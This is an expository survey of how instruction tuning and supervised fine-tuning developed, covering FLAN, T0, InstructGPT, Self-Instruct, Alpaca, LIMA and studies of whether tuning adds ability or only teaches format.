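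Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, tested this possibility on the dataset from *Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022), which expanded Natural Instructions to more than 1,600 tasks. They reduced the task definitions to lists of possible answers. For example, the definition of a task that asked which of two sentences would make a story incoherent became "Label: 1. Label: 2." For tasks with free-text answers, they deleted the definition. A T5 model with 770 million weights, trained and tested this way, did almost as well on unseen tasks as one given the full definitions. Wrong worked examples in the training prompts also did little harm when there were no more than 50 training examples per task.

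Learning the answer format could account for much of the improvement. Before tuning, only 27% of the model's answers to classification questions were among the permitted labels. After tuning on one example per task, 97% were, and the share of correct answers rose from about 13% to 43%. Picking a permitted label at random would have scored 42.6%. With 200 examples per task, the model reached 52%, so more training taught it something beyond the format.

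This doesn't explain T0's results, because Sanh and colleagues scored it differently. They took whichever permitted answer the model gave the highest probability, so even an untuned model could not answer in the wrong format. Wang and colleagues report that, by this method, the T5 model behind T0 scored 43.2% and T0 itself scored 62.5%, while guessing would score 41.7%. Tuning may have corrected a bias towards certain label words, such as "yes", but teaching the model which answers were allowed can't explain the 19-point gain.

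Other experiments suggest that models do use some of the meaning of an instruction. In *Did You Read the Instructions?*, Yin, Vig and colleagues (2023) sorted the parts of each definition in the same dataset by type, then removed one type at a time and retrained the model. Without any information about the output labels, the score of a T5 model with 3 billion weights on classification tasks fell from 70.8 to 55.3, about as low as with no definition. Removing descriptions of the input mattered much less, and a smaller T5 did slightly better without them.

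The meaning of the labels mattered as well as their format. On tasks whose labels had already appeared in training, removing the explanation of what each label meant lowered scores by 13 points on average. The models had learned these words as possible answers, but "yes" can mean different things in different tasks, so they still needed the explanation. Word order also affected scores. Across all tasks, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 44.3 with no definition, 48.6 with the definition's words shuffled and 53.6 with the definition intact. Shuffling therefore preserved about half of the definition's benefit, even though the shuffled text would be hard for a person to read.

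Larger models may depend more on the full instruction, but the evidence is mixed. When Yin and colleagues removed the explanations of labels, their model with 3 billion weights lost over 9 points on classification, while the one with 770 million lost under 3. But when Kung and Peng retrained LLaMA, which has 7 billion weights, on stripped definitions, it lost only about 3 points. Alpaca, a version of LLaMA already tuned on 52,000 varied instructions, lost nearly 10 points on free-text tasks when Kung and Peng gave it stripped definitions at test time. They had not retrained it on such definitions, so part of the loss may come from the unfamiliar format. Still, Alpaca's training was closer to that of a chat assistant, and an open request such as "tell me how to book a flight" gives the model no list of labels to rely on.

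### Were the new tasks really new?

A held-out task may also resemble some of the tasks in the tuning data. Mishra and colleagues' results with different held-out sets fit this explanation:

| Tasks held out | Without instructions | With instructions | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question-writing task | 20 | 56 | 36 |
| All tasks from the same source dataset | 37 | 51 | 14 |
| All question-writing tasks | 6 | 17 | 11 |

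BART gained most when other question-writing tasks stayed in the training data, and least when the researchers removed the whole category. The rows use different test tasks, so their scores aren't strictly comparable, but the gain in the last row shows that BART could improve without closely related training tasks.

He, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *The Right Time Matters*, looked at similarity between individual examples instead of tasks. They tuned LLaMA-2-7B on several instruction datasets and tested it repeatedly on unseen tasks. On one of them, scores rose from about 15 to over 35 after only 160 training examples. A gain this quick could simply mean that the model had learned the answer format, but the order of the examples also mattered. When they grouped the training data by task, the loss on some unseen tasks fell suddenly at particular points in training. They measured similarity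 in meaning and found that these drops came when the model reached examples close to the test data. Training on such examples early improved generalisation.

He and colleagues conclude that models generalise to unseen tasks largely by generalising to examples similar to those in their training data. They mainly measured loss, which can fall without answers becoming more useful, so this is weaker evidence about what a user would notice. But it exposes a weakness in experiments like FLAN's. Holding out a cluster removes the tasks that researchers consider related, but a question in a reading test can still closely resemble one in an inference test.

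## Why did it become the standard first step?

The datasets behind FLAN and T0 came from research on language tasks. OpenAI instead built its training data around what its customers wanted from GPT-3, which was mostly help with writing. It used this data to train InstructGPT in three stages: SFT on demonstrations, training a reward model on comparisons, and reinforcement learning against that reward model. In the talk *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) calls these the canonical three steps.

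### How OpenAI collected the data

OpenAI wanted realistic instructions to train on, but customers rarely sent GPT-3 plain instructions, presumably because it handled them badly. Ouyang and colleagues therefore asked their contractors to write the first prompts. Some were tasks the contractors chose themselves, some combined an instruction with several solved examples, and others were based on uses that people had described when applying for access to GPT-3. OpenAI trained the first InstructGPT model on these prompts with SFT alone and released it to customers in early 2021. The prompts that customers typed into this model supplied most of the data for the later stages.

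The roughly 40 contractors had passed a screening test in which they flagged sensitive text, ranked responses and wrote replies to delicate prompts. The researchers looked for about 75% agreement with their own judgements and an average writing score of 6 out of 7.

The table shows the number of training prompts at each stage and who wrote them.

| Stage | What the contractors added | Prompts from contractors | Prompts from customers | Total |
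|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | A written response | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 |
| Reward model | A ranking of four to nine responses | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 |
| Reinforcement learning | Nothing | 0 | 31,144 | 31,144 |

Only 11% of the prompts with demonstrations came from customers. The total number of prompts also overstates their variety, because the researchers turned a single instruction into several prompts by pairing it with different sets of solved examples. Most demonstrations were short, with a median length of 18 tokens for contractors' prompts and 39 for customers' prompts.

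### Which models did the raters prefer?

Ouyang and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion weights and tested them on prompts from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data. From worst to best, raters ranked plain GPT-3, GPT-3 with a crafted prompt, the SFT model, and the model that had also gone through reinforcement learning. To find a strong prompt for GPT-3, two of the researchers spent an hour each searching, and the team used the one the reward model scored highest.

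Raters preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They preferred it to GPT-3 with the crafted prompt 71% of the time, and to GPT-3 with only supervised fine-tuning (SFT) about 73% of the time. Because the last two rates are so close, reinforcement learning probably improved on SFT by more than SFT improved on a good prompt.

The paper's most famous result is that raters preferred the InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to GPT-3 with 175 billion, even when GPT-3 had the crafted prompt. This result came from the full pipeline, not SFT alone. After SFT, the small model went through reinforcement learning on scores from a reward model with 6 billion weights, more than four times its size.

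The test prompts might have favoured InstructGPT, because customers had written them for earlier InstructGPT models. Ouyang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, and the results were similar.

### Why did the FLAN and T0 data do worse?

Ouyang and colleagues also tuned the largest GPT-3 on the FLAN data and, separately, on the T0 data, using about a million examples each time. Raters scored both models higher than plain GPT-3 and about level with GPT-3 given the crafted prompt. But the SFT model did better after training on only about 13,000 demonstrations. Against it, the FLAN version won 30% of comparisons and the T0 version 27%. Longer training would probably not have helped, since the FLAN version's reward-model score stopped rising after about 400,000 examples.

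The researchers suggest two reasons. Research datasets tend to cover tasks that a program can score, such as classification and question answering. These made up only about 18% of customers' prompts, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The datasets may also have too little variety in their inputs, at least among the kinds that real users would write.

The first explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't isolate it. The models learned from different responses as well as different prompts. Contractors from the same team wrote the demonstrations and judged the results, and the researchers used a reward model trained on the team's preferences to select the version of each model. Some of the SFT model's advantage may therefore have come from answering in a style the contractors liked. The customers' wording is unlikely to explain much of the advantage, since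 contractors wrote almost nine-tenths of the prompts.

### Why do SFT before reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce responses that the model produces. In the earlier worked example, the base model had a 1 in 500 chance of answering "Paris" and stopping there. Ouyang and colleagues used 256,000 sampled responses in their reinforcement learning. About 500 of them would be the wanted answer at the base model's rate, compared with about 184,000 at the tuned model's rate of 72%. The rate would rise during training in either case, but training has little to reinforce at first if the model rarely produces a good response.

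*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) gives one reason for using SFT before reinforcement learning. The paper describes a method developed at Anthropic in which a model criticises and revises its own responses according to written principles, and is then trained on the revised responses with SFT. The main purpose of this step was to shift the model's responses so that reinforcement learning needed less exploration (trying out different responses) and less training.

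SFT also produces responses that are worth comparing. Most of the responses that contractors ranked for Ouyang and colleagues came from SFT models. If GPT-3 had answered the request about the moon landing with nine different lists of further questions, ranking them would have revealed little about what makes a good explanation. Manning likewise describes the question-and-answer format as a foundation for collecting preferences and for reinforcement learning.

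Another use of the SFT model is as the reference for the KL penalty. For a prompt x and response y, InstructGPT's reinforcement learning maximised

r(x, y) − β log [p_RL(y | x) / p_SFT(y | x)]

where r is the reward model's score, p_RL and p_SFT are the probabilities that the two models give the response, and β is 0.02. Suppose that training has made each token of a 100-token response twice as likely as it was under the SFT model. The logarithm is then 100 × log 2, or about 69, and the penalty is about 1.4 points. The change pays off only if the response scores at least 1.4 points more than the alternatives. Under the Bradley–Terry model, raters would prefer a response with that lead about 80% of the time.

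If the reference were a base model, the penalty would pull the model being trained back towards just continuing the prompt. This is a reasonable argument for using an SFT model, but there is little evidence for it. Ouyang and colleagues tried GPT-3 as the reference and got similar results. But they were testing whether a stronger penalty could prevent losses on standard language tests, so the experiment doesn't show much about how well the model would answer ordinary requests.

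Instruction tuning also had a practical benefit, which is better documented. Ouyang and colleagues explain that they could collect instructions from customers only once they had a model that accepted them. With the first supervised fine-tuned model, OpenAI could offer customers such a model and collect their prompts before reinforcement learning began.

Not every part of the pipeline depended on SFT. The reward model worked about equally well whether it started from GPT-3 or from an SFT model. Reinforcement learning also started from a model with much lighter SFT than the one raters judged. The starting model made two passes through the demonstrations instead of 16, with some pre-training text mixed in.

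Anthropic showed that a developer could do without demonstrations. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained models of up to 52 billion weights using comparisons but no SFT stage. The only steps they considered essential were collecting human feedback, training a reward model and RLHF. In one test, crowdworkers preferred the best model's responses to those of hired professional writers about 57% of the time, although the researchers warn that this may not reflect performance on real tasks.

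They still needed a model that behaved like an assistant before they could collect comparisons. Their first 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmfulness came from a model that had learned to act as if a long prompt were always present. SFT was therefore not the only way to get a usable starting model.

### The alternative: long prompts and context distillation

The method behind Anthropic's starting model grew out of a prompt of 14 invented conversations that Askell and colleagues placed before the user's message. The prompt took up space that the user's conversation could have filled, and it would have been too long for GPT-3's context window. The model also had to process the prompt every time, which used extra computing power and memory.

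Askell and colleagues' solution was context distillation, which trains a model to behave without the prompt as it would with it. Let C be the prompt, X a text, p₀ the original model and p_θ the model in training. The loss is

L(θ) = KL(p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X))

In context distillation, the original model reads the prompt and then the text, and gives a probability to every possible next token at each position. The model in training reads the same text without the prompt and learns to match those probabilities. SFT, by contrast, gives the model one correct token at each position. Training on the prompt itself would make the model more likely to write similar conversations, including the user's side.

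Distillation removed most of the practical drawbacks of a long prompt with little loss in quality. Raters preferred the model with the full prompt over the distilled model about 53% of the time. Distillation also needed no demonstrations beyond the conversations in the prompt.

The loss in context distillation is lowest when the new model exactly matches the prompted one. The method can therefore reduce the computation needed to use a prompt, but it isn't designed to improve on the prompt's results. Demonstrations and comparisons can give the model new information about what people want. In Ouyang and colleagues' tests, SFT beat a crafted prompt, although that prompt was much shorter than Askell and colleagues'. In Anthropic's tests, crowdworkers preferred the models trained with RLHF to the context-distilled one.

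By December 2022, Bai and colleagues had dropped context distillation and were running RLHF directly on pre-trained models. They explain in *Constitutional AI* that reinforcement learning improved the models far more, so distilling the prompt beforehand brought little benefit. Skipping this step was probably easier because they already had comparisons from earlier assistants.

This explains why Anthropic stopped using the method, but not why other developers chose SFT. None of these papers compares context distillation with SFT on thousands of human demonstrations. SFT probably became standard partly because it was simple. A developer could correct a particular fault by adding examples of the right behaviour, whereas a prompt has limited room for examples.

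### What did each stage cost?

Ouyang and colleagues give the computing cost in petaflop/s-days. One such unit is the work of a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second for a whole day. For the model with 175 billion weights, the figures were:

| Stage | Petaflop/s-days | Share of pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training GPT-3 | 3,640 | 100% |
| SFT | 4.9 | 0.13% |
| Reinforcement learning, with pre-training text mixed in | 60 | 1.6% |

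These figures leave out the contractors' pay, which the paper doesn't report. It says only that the data and all the training runs, including experiments, cost a fraction of what OpenAI spent training GPT-3.

SFT was also simpler to run. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning involved four models: the model being trained, a fixed reference model for the KL penalty, the reward model, and a value model that predicted the reward. The researchers kept the reward model at 6 billion weights partly because training a larger one could be unstable. SFT needed only one model and used the same loss as pre-training, so a team that could already train language models needed little new code.

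Post-training as a whole once used little computing compared with pre-training, but this is no longer true. According to estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which Lambert reproduces, post-training and reinforcement learning rose from 5% of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined computing in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026, while pre-training fell from 67% to 7%. Lambert attributes the increase mainly to large-scale reinforcement learning.

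### Self-Instruct: a model writes its own training data

In 2022, data was the expensive part of SFT for a small team, because people had to think of varied tasks and know enough to write good answers. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 do most of this work, starting from 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written.

They made use of a base model's habit of continuing a list of requests with more requests. Their procedure had four steps:

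1. The software put eight instructions into a numbered list, usually six by people and two by the model, and GPT-3 continued the list with new ones.
2. GPT-3 judged whether each new instruction was a classification task.
3. GPT-3 wrote an input, where the task needed one, and an output. For classification tasks it chose the labels first and then wrote an input for each. Otherwise the examples tended to favour one label. For instance, when the task was to detect grammatical errors, GPT-3 mostly wrote correct sentences.
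4. The software discarded instructions that were too similar to existing ones, mentioned things such as images, or failed other simple checks. The remaining instructions could then serve as examples for the next round.

The result was 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples, for about $600 in OpenAI fees. Many of the examples were wrong. One of the researchers checked a random sample of 200 and found that 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the outputs were correct and acceptable. The instruction, input and output were all valid in just 54% of the examples.

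The team tuned GPT-3 on this data through OpenAI's fine-tuning service for $338. On 119 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, its average score for word overlap with the reference answers rose from 6.8 to 39.9 out of 100. An early InstructGPT model, closest to plain SFT on human demonstrations, scored 40.8. The gain is a little misleading because untuned GPT-3 often failed to stop writing and the researchers had set no stopping rule. A fairer comparison is with GPT-3 tuned on a similar amount of T0's data, which scored 37.9.

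The gap was larger on 252 new instructions about everyday uses such as email, social media and programming, where the model tuned on its own examples did much better than versions of GPT-3 tuned on data from T0 or Super-NaturalInstructions. It gave an acceptable answer only 5 percentage points less often than the early InstructGPT model. This supports Ouyang and colleagues' view that a dataset should resemble what users ask for, even if some of its answers are wrong. However, the two people who rated the responses had also helped write the test instructions, though they did not know which model had produced each response.

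After about 16,000 instructions, more data of the same quality brought little improvement, but better answers helped more. When Wang and colleagues had a newer InstructGPT model rewrite all the outputs, the tuned GPT-3 did 10% better in the human evaluation. The tuned model was then learning from a stronger one, so the approach was no longer purely self-instruction.

### Alpaca and the spread after ChatGPT

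ChatGPT's release in November 2022 drew wide attention to models that follow instructions, but outside researchers could not inspect or retrain it, so a team at Stanford University set out to build a model that they could. *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) identified two obstacles for anyone on an academic budget: getting a strong base model and good instruction data. Meta had just solved the first by releasing LLaMA to researchers. For the second, the Stanford team simplified Self-Instruct's procedure and used text-davinci-003, a stronger OpenAI model that was already post-trained, to write both the instructions and the responses.

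The team collected 52,000 examples this way and used them to tune the 7-billion-weight LLaMA model in three hours on eight graphics processors. They used the ordinary training software from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and tools. The table compares the costs of the three SFT projects, excluding pre-training.

| Model | Weights | Training data | Cost of data | Cost of tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
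| InstructGPT, SFT stage | 175 billion | About 13,000 demonstrations by contractors | Not published | 4.9 petaflop/s-days |
| GPT-3 with Self-Instruct | 175 billion | 52,445 instructions by GPT-3 | About $600 | $338 |
| Alpaca | 7 billion | 52,000 examples by text-davinci-003 | Under $500 | Under $100 |

Five of the student authors compared Alpaca with text-davinci-003 without knowing which model had written which response. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. The result attracted attention because text-davinci-003 was one of OpenAI's best models, but this doesn't show that the two models were equally good. With 179 comparisons, Alpaca's true win rate could easily have been anywhere from 43% to 58%. The test also covered single requests, not conversations.

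Taori and colleagues call their evaluation preliminary and list several weaknesses. Alpaca made up facts more often than text-davinci-003, the model it had learned from, and in one example named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania instead of Dodoma. Its answers were also short, like those of text-davinci-003. The team soon closed the public demonstration, citing hosting costs and weak content filters. They also ruled out commercial use because of LLaMA's licence, OpenAI's ban on using its models to build competitors, and the lack of adequate safety measures.

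The Alpaca team had published its data and recipe, so other people could now repeat the process. The programmer Simon Willison noted in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development* that, on the day of Alpaca's release, a developer reported running LLaMA on a Pixel 6 phone at 26 seconds per token. A day later, an older phone needed only one second per token.

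Taori and colleagues document that a limited budget shaped their choices. Cost and simplicity were probably also why so many other developers adopted SFT, though this is an inference from the circumstances. A team could try SFT for a few hundred dollars with software it already had, whereas RLHF required comparisons, a reward model and a more complicated training run. The availability of LLaMA and the example of ChatGPT must have contributed too, because cheap tuning was of little use without a good base model and a reason to want an assistant.

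### From human writers to models

Using models to write training data, as Alpaca did early on, became normal practice. Manning describes a shift from fairly small sets of human-written examples to large datasets written mostly by models. About a million well-chosen prompts are usually enough to prepare a model for RLHF, and adding more brings diminishing returns. Paying people to write that many responses would be expensive. The data can also contain some errors, because later stages of training can correct them.

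People still wrote Self-Instruct's 175 starting tasks, and human feedback had shaped the model that produced Alpaca's responses. A model trained on such responses therefore picks up some of the preferences of the people who trained the earlier model, and its developer may not know who those people were or what instructions they had received.

Recipes have become much more complicated since InstructGPT. Lambert describes pipelines with several rounds of training. In each round, models write new responses, and a reward model or another language model scores them. In a design that several developers adopted in 2026, SFT first produces a shared model. The developer then trains copies of it as specialists in different subjects and combines their abilities in one final model.

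## Does it add abilities or bring out existing ones?

The SFT stage of InstructGPT was tiny compared with pre-training. Perhaps so little training was enough because GPT-3 could already do most of what the contractors demonstrated and only had to learn to do it on request. In their LIMA paper, Zhou and colleagues generalized this idea as the superficial alignment hypothesis, according to which a model acquires almost all of its knowledge and capabilities during pre-training, and later training teaches it which formats to use with people.

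If this is right, a fairly small set of examples should be enough to tune a strong base model. Developers who want a more capable assistant should then work on pre-training instead of collecting more demonstrations.

### LIMA

To test the prediction, Zhou and colleagues tuned the LLaMA model with 65 billion weights on 1,000 examples, without using comparisons between responses or reinforcement learning. They took 400 examples from Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow and 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction, wrote 200 themselves, and added one example from each of 50 tasks in Super-NaturalInstructions. They wanted varied prompts but responses in the uniform style of a helpful assistant, so they kept only well-rated Stack Exchange answers of 1,200 to 4,096 characters and excluded any written in the first person.

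Crowdworkers then compared LIMA with other models of April 2023 on 300 new prompts:

| Other model | Workers preferred LIMA or saw no difference |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 43% |
| Claude | 46% |
| Bard | 58% |
| text-davinci-003 | 65% |

These figures include ties, so workers preferred GPT-4 outright 57% of the time. But the other models were commercial products, and most had gone through far more training after pre-training. LIMA also beat a version of the same LLaMA model tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. Alpaca's data contained short responses generated by another model, so this comparison shows that a few good examples can beat many mediocre ones, but not that more good examples would be useless.

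The researchers tested that separately, in ablations on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. ChatGPT graded the helpfulness of the responses from 1 to 6.

- **Diversity:** 2,000 examples from Stack Exchange gave better results than 2,000 from wikiHow, where every prompt is a "how to" question. The two sites also differ in other ways, as the researchers acknowledge.
- **Quality:** Without the filters for quality and style, the Stack Exchange data produced a model that scored about half a point lower.
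- **Quantity:** Up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples brought no improvement.

The quantity result supports the hypothesis most directly, but it depends on ChatGPT's grades of responses to mostly conversational prompts. Those grades may not reflect whether a calculation is right.

LIMA's original training data contained no conversations, and in ten test conversations the model failed on 15 of 42 turns. After Zhou and colleagues added 30 sample dialogues and retrained it, it failed on one of 46 turns, and the share of excellent responses rose from 45% to 76%. Thirty dialogues seem too few to teach a model conversation from scratch, so they probably brought out an ability it had learned from pre-training text. However, the test was small, and the researchers graded the responses themselves.

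Zhou and colleagues also point out that LIMA was less robust than commercial models, and that an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt could lead to a weak response.

### Training on responses alone

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, removed even more of the training signal. They tuned two 7-billion-weight base models, Llama 2 and OLMo, on LIMA's responses but replaced every instruction with an empty string, a method they call response tuning. This trains the model on what responses look like in general, but not on which response belongs to which instruction.

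The response-tuned Llama 2 had a length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate of 43.3% against the same model tuned on LIMA's full pairs, while the base model's win rate against that version was 2.4%. For OLMo, the corresponding figures were 43.7% and 4.7%.

Response tuning seems to work even when few responses reveal the instruction by repeating the question. Slightly under 10% of LIMA's responses begin with such repetition. When the researchers removed most of it and retrained both versions of OLMo, response tuning still won 43.3% of comparisons. Replacing the words "user" and "assistant" in the chat template with meaningless letters also made little difference.

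The models must therefore have learned during pre-training how to match responses to instructions. Yet base models often fail to answer. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that a base model may give the right response a higher probability than a response to a different instruction, but give an even higher probability to text that isn't a response.

To check this, they drew pairs of instructions and responses at random from Alpaca's data. For an instruction x with its own response y, and a response y′ to a different instruction, they tested whether

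P(y | x) > P(y′ | x)

A model that ignored the instruction would pass half the time, since each response would be equally likely to have the higher probability. The base Llama 2 passed 80.4% of the time and the instruction-tuned version 77.4%. For OLMo, the rates were 74.5% and 74.3%, so tuning did not improve the matching in either model.

An invented example shows how response tuning could work on such a model. Suppose someone asks for a tiramisu recipe. The base model has a 90% chance of continuing with another request, a 0.1% chance of giving a tiramisu recipe and a 0.001% chance of giving an answer about income tax. Training on responses makes both answers 10,000 times as likely relative to the other request. If these are the only three options, the recipe now has a probability of 91%, the other request 8% and the tax answer 1%. The training hasn't changed the ranking of the two answers,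 but the model now usually gives the recipe.

The ranking test is fairly easy, though. Two random instructions are usually about different subjects, so a model can pass by matching a text about mascarpone to a question about tiramisu. It doesn't have to rank a correct answer above a wrong one on the same subject.

An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, independently tried response tuning on four newer models and three datasets. People judged 84% of the responses from a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion weights acceptable, and 90% from one with 9 billion. Including the instructions in training improved results on requests with several separate requirements. A response-tuned Llama 3.1 met 69% of the requirements, while the version trained on the full pairs met 77%. For the larger Gemma 2, the figures were 74% and 79%. Models trained with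 the instructions also more often used a fitting layout, such as a list for a request to brainstorm.

### Poems, chess games and three rules

Hewitt and colleagues next asked whether the responses even had to be suitable for general requests. They tuned the same two base models on pairs from a single narrow task and again measured the win rate against a model tuned on LIMA:

| Training data | Llama 2 | OLMo |
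|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| School mathematics problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

The poetry data consisted of 571 poems, each with a prompt asking for a poem of that title. A model tuned only on these poems still gave ordinary prose answers to ordinary questions. The models kept to the style of their training data mainly when the request resembled it, though small habits carried over. For example, the model tuned on mathematics usually ended its answers with four hash signs and a number, as the training solutions did. The exception was the model tuned on chess games, which answered almost everything with chess moves. The researchers suspect this is because chess games nearly always open in one of a few ways.

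These models still did much worse than those tuned on LIMA's responses, so broad examples help. But narrow examples were enough to stop the models from simply continuing the prompt.

In a final experiment, the researchers didn't train the model at all. They multiplied the base model's probability for each possible next token w, after the text x, by a probability from a few hand-written rules:

p(w | x) = p_base(w | x) · p_rules(w | x) / Z(x)

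Z(x) rescales the results so that they add up to 1. There were three rules:

1. The longer the response, the more likely the token that ends it.
2. Fifteen tokens have a permanently altered probability. For example, the left angle bracket, which base models copy from the template, becomes much less likely, as do "I" and "We", with which they often begin a mistaken refusal.
3. Tokens that the response already contains become less likely.

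With these rules, Llama 2 won 24.4% of comparisons, about as many as it won after tuning on mathematics. Removing the first rule lowered this to 10.4%, removing the second to 16.3%, and removing the third to 14.3%.

The rules contain no facts about any subject, so the content of the answers must have come from pre-training. The standard was low, however: the paper's three sample answers were all coherent, but the researchers considered only one really good. Part of the gain may also come from less repetition, since Hewitt and colleagues always picked the most likely token, and Zhao and colleagues found that such decoding settings matter a great deal for base models.

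### Accuracy keeps improving after style

Most of this evidence consists of judges' preferences between responses to open-ended requests. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, used tests with objective scores instead, covering mathematics, programming, instruction following and questions that need several steps. They tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral base models on increasing numbers of examples, from 100 up to as many as 10,000. Accuracy P rose with the number of examples D roughly as a power law:

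P ∝ D^(1/b)

If b were 10, for instance, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by 10^0.1, or about 1.26. The law can't hold indefinitely, because accuracy can't exceed 100%, but the curves kept rising after a few hundred examples, where the hypothesis suggests they would flatten.

The researchers then had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of error. Each training solution had a fixed layout, in which smaller questions and their answers led to a final result. The models had mostly learned this layout after 100 examples, but reasoning errors kept falling as the training sets grew to their full sizes of 7,500 mathematics problems and 2,700 multi-step questions.

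They also tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on LIMA's 1,000 examples and compared it with the same model tuned on 1,000 examples of the task in question. GPT-4o judged which responses were better.

| Test | Accuracy, LIMA data | Accuracy, task data | Judge preferred LIMA model | Judge preferred task model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| Multi-step questions | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% |

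In mathematics, the judge overwhelmingly preferred the model that was usually wrong, perhaps because the other model wrote terse solutions that looked less like a chatbot's answers. Judges don't always make this mistake, since on the multi-step questions it preferred the more accurate model. But the mathematics result weakens LIMA's evidence, which consisted largely of judges' preferences.

People can also mistake a similar style for similar ability. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the resulting responses at least as good as ChatGPT's. The tuned models' style was close to ChatGPT's. When ChatGPT used a list, LLaMA also used one 13% of the time before tuning and 81% afterwards, compared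 with 83% for a second response from ChatGPT. Yet the models became no more accurate on tests of knowledge and programming. On Natural Questions, which asks for facts found in Wikipedia, LLaMA with 13 billion weights fell from 20% to 15%, while ChatGPT scored 31%.

This counts against LIMA's evaluation method but supports the hypothesis. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that a model's abilities come mainly from pre-training, and that tuning helps it use knowledge it already has. In their experiments, using a larger base model improved accuracy much more than adding ChatGPT data did.

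Tuning the model instead on about 6,000 questions like those in Natural Questions, with ChatGPT's answers, raised its accuracy on that test to 27%. The training questions are unlikely to have contained many of the test answers, so the model may mainly have learned to reply with a short fact. The test requires an exact match, which would also explain part of the fall after training on conversations, since a correct answer inside a long reply may not count.

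### Was the mathematics already there?

The improvement in mathematics from 14.7% to 46.5% may not be a new ability either, because the base model may already have been able to solve many of the problems. An and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights on GSM8K before any tuning, and it scored 55.7% with eight worked solutions in the prompt. The model is slightly newer and the prompt is different, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. Still, a closely related base model did better with eight examples in its prompt than Llama 3 did after tuning on LIMA's 1,000. LIMA's examples may have failed to bring out an ability the model already had.

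The power law may also partly reflect the extra training that comes with extra examples. Raghavendra and colleagues made three passes through every dataset, so a model with ten times as many examples also received about ten times as many weight updates. Kopiczko and colleagues separated the number of examples from the amount of training in experiments with worked solutions, and found that repeating a small set many times worked better than a single pass through a large one.

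*LIMO* (2025) argues that a few hundred detailed solutions are enough to bring out advanced mathematical reasoning in a model whose pre-training included a great deal of mathematics. Its model outperformed others trained on 100 times as much data by 40.5 percentage points on unfamiliar tests. The number of examples a model needs therefore depends on its pre-training and on the examples themselves, and there is no fixed number above which training changes ability rather than just style.

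Style and ability are also hard to separate in a single response. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) isolated the part of tuning that a change to the model's final layer could reproduce. This part mostly affected how the model organised its answers, for example by making it begin with "To find" and continue in numbered steps, but it also made more of the answers correct. A model that writes out intermediate results can use them in later steps, so a change of format can raise accuracy without adding knowledge.

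### Measuring the length of a program

Much of the disagreement comes from the hypothesis's undefined terms, such as "knowledge", "capabilities" and "format". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced them with a quantity that researchers can estimate. They define the complexity of a task T at a score δ as the length in bits of the shortest program P that reaches that score:

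C(T_δ) = min { len(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

They then let the program use a model's weights θ without counting their length:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score(P_θ) ≥ δ }

The amount of information a model contains about a task is the difference between how long a program must be to do the task without the model and with it. Solving school mathematics problems from scratch would presumably take a very long program, since it would have to process English and plan a calculation. With a language model available, a short prompt might be enough. On this definition, the hypothesis is that many useful tasks are complex by themselves but simple for a program that can call on a pre-trained model.

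No procedure can find the shortest program in general, so the researchers built many programs and measured their lengths. Each length is an upper limit on the true complexity. Some programs stored a prompt, others stored training examples and retrained the model on them, and others stored the weights of a LoRA adapter. The length included the Python script and its stored data, but not standard software libraries.

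The programs used the model's own predictions to compress prompts and training examples. A token the model gives probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a token with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. Text the model already rates as likely therefore adds almost nothing to the program's length, and most of the compressed length comes from text it rates as unlikely.

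The base models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K with a minimal prompt. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 to 72.2%. A program of 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes) raised it to 78.4%, and much longer programs didn't improve the score substantially. By comparison, even the smaller 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 had trained on about 24 terabytes of text.

The shorter program is the stronger evidence. Nobody could teach a model arithmetic and English in 545 bytes, more than half of which is the script, so the base model must already have had the ability to solve most of these problems. The 151-kilobyte program has room for about 25,000 words of ordinary text, enough for a small mathematics textbook, so some of the last six points could come from something the model had not known.

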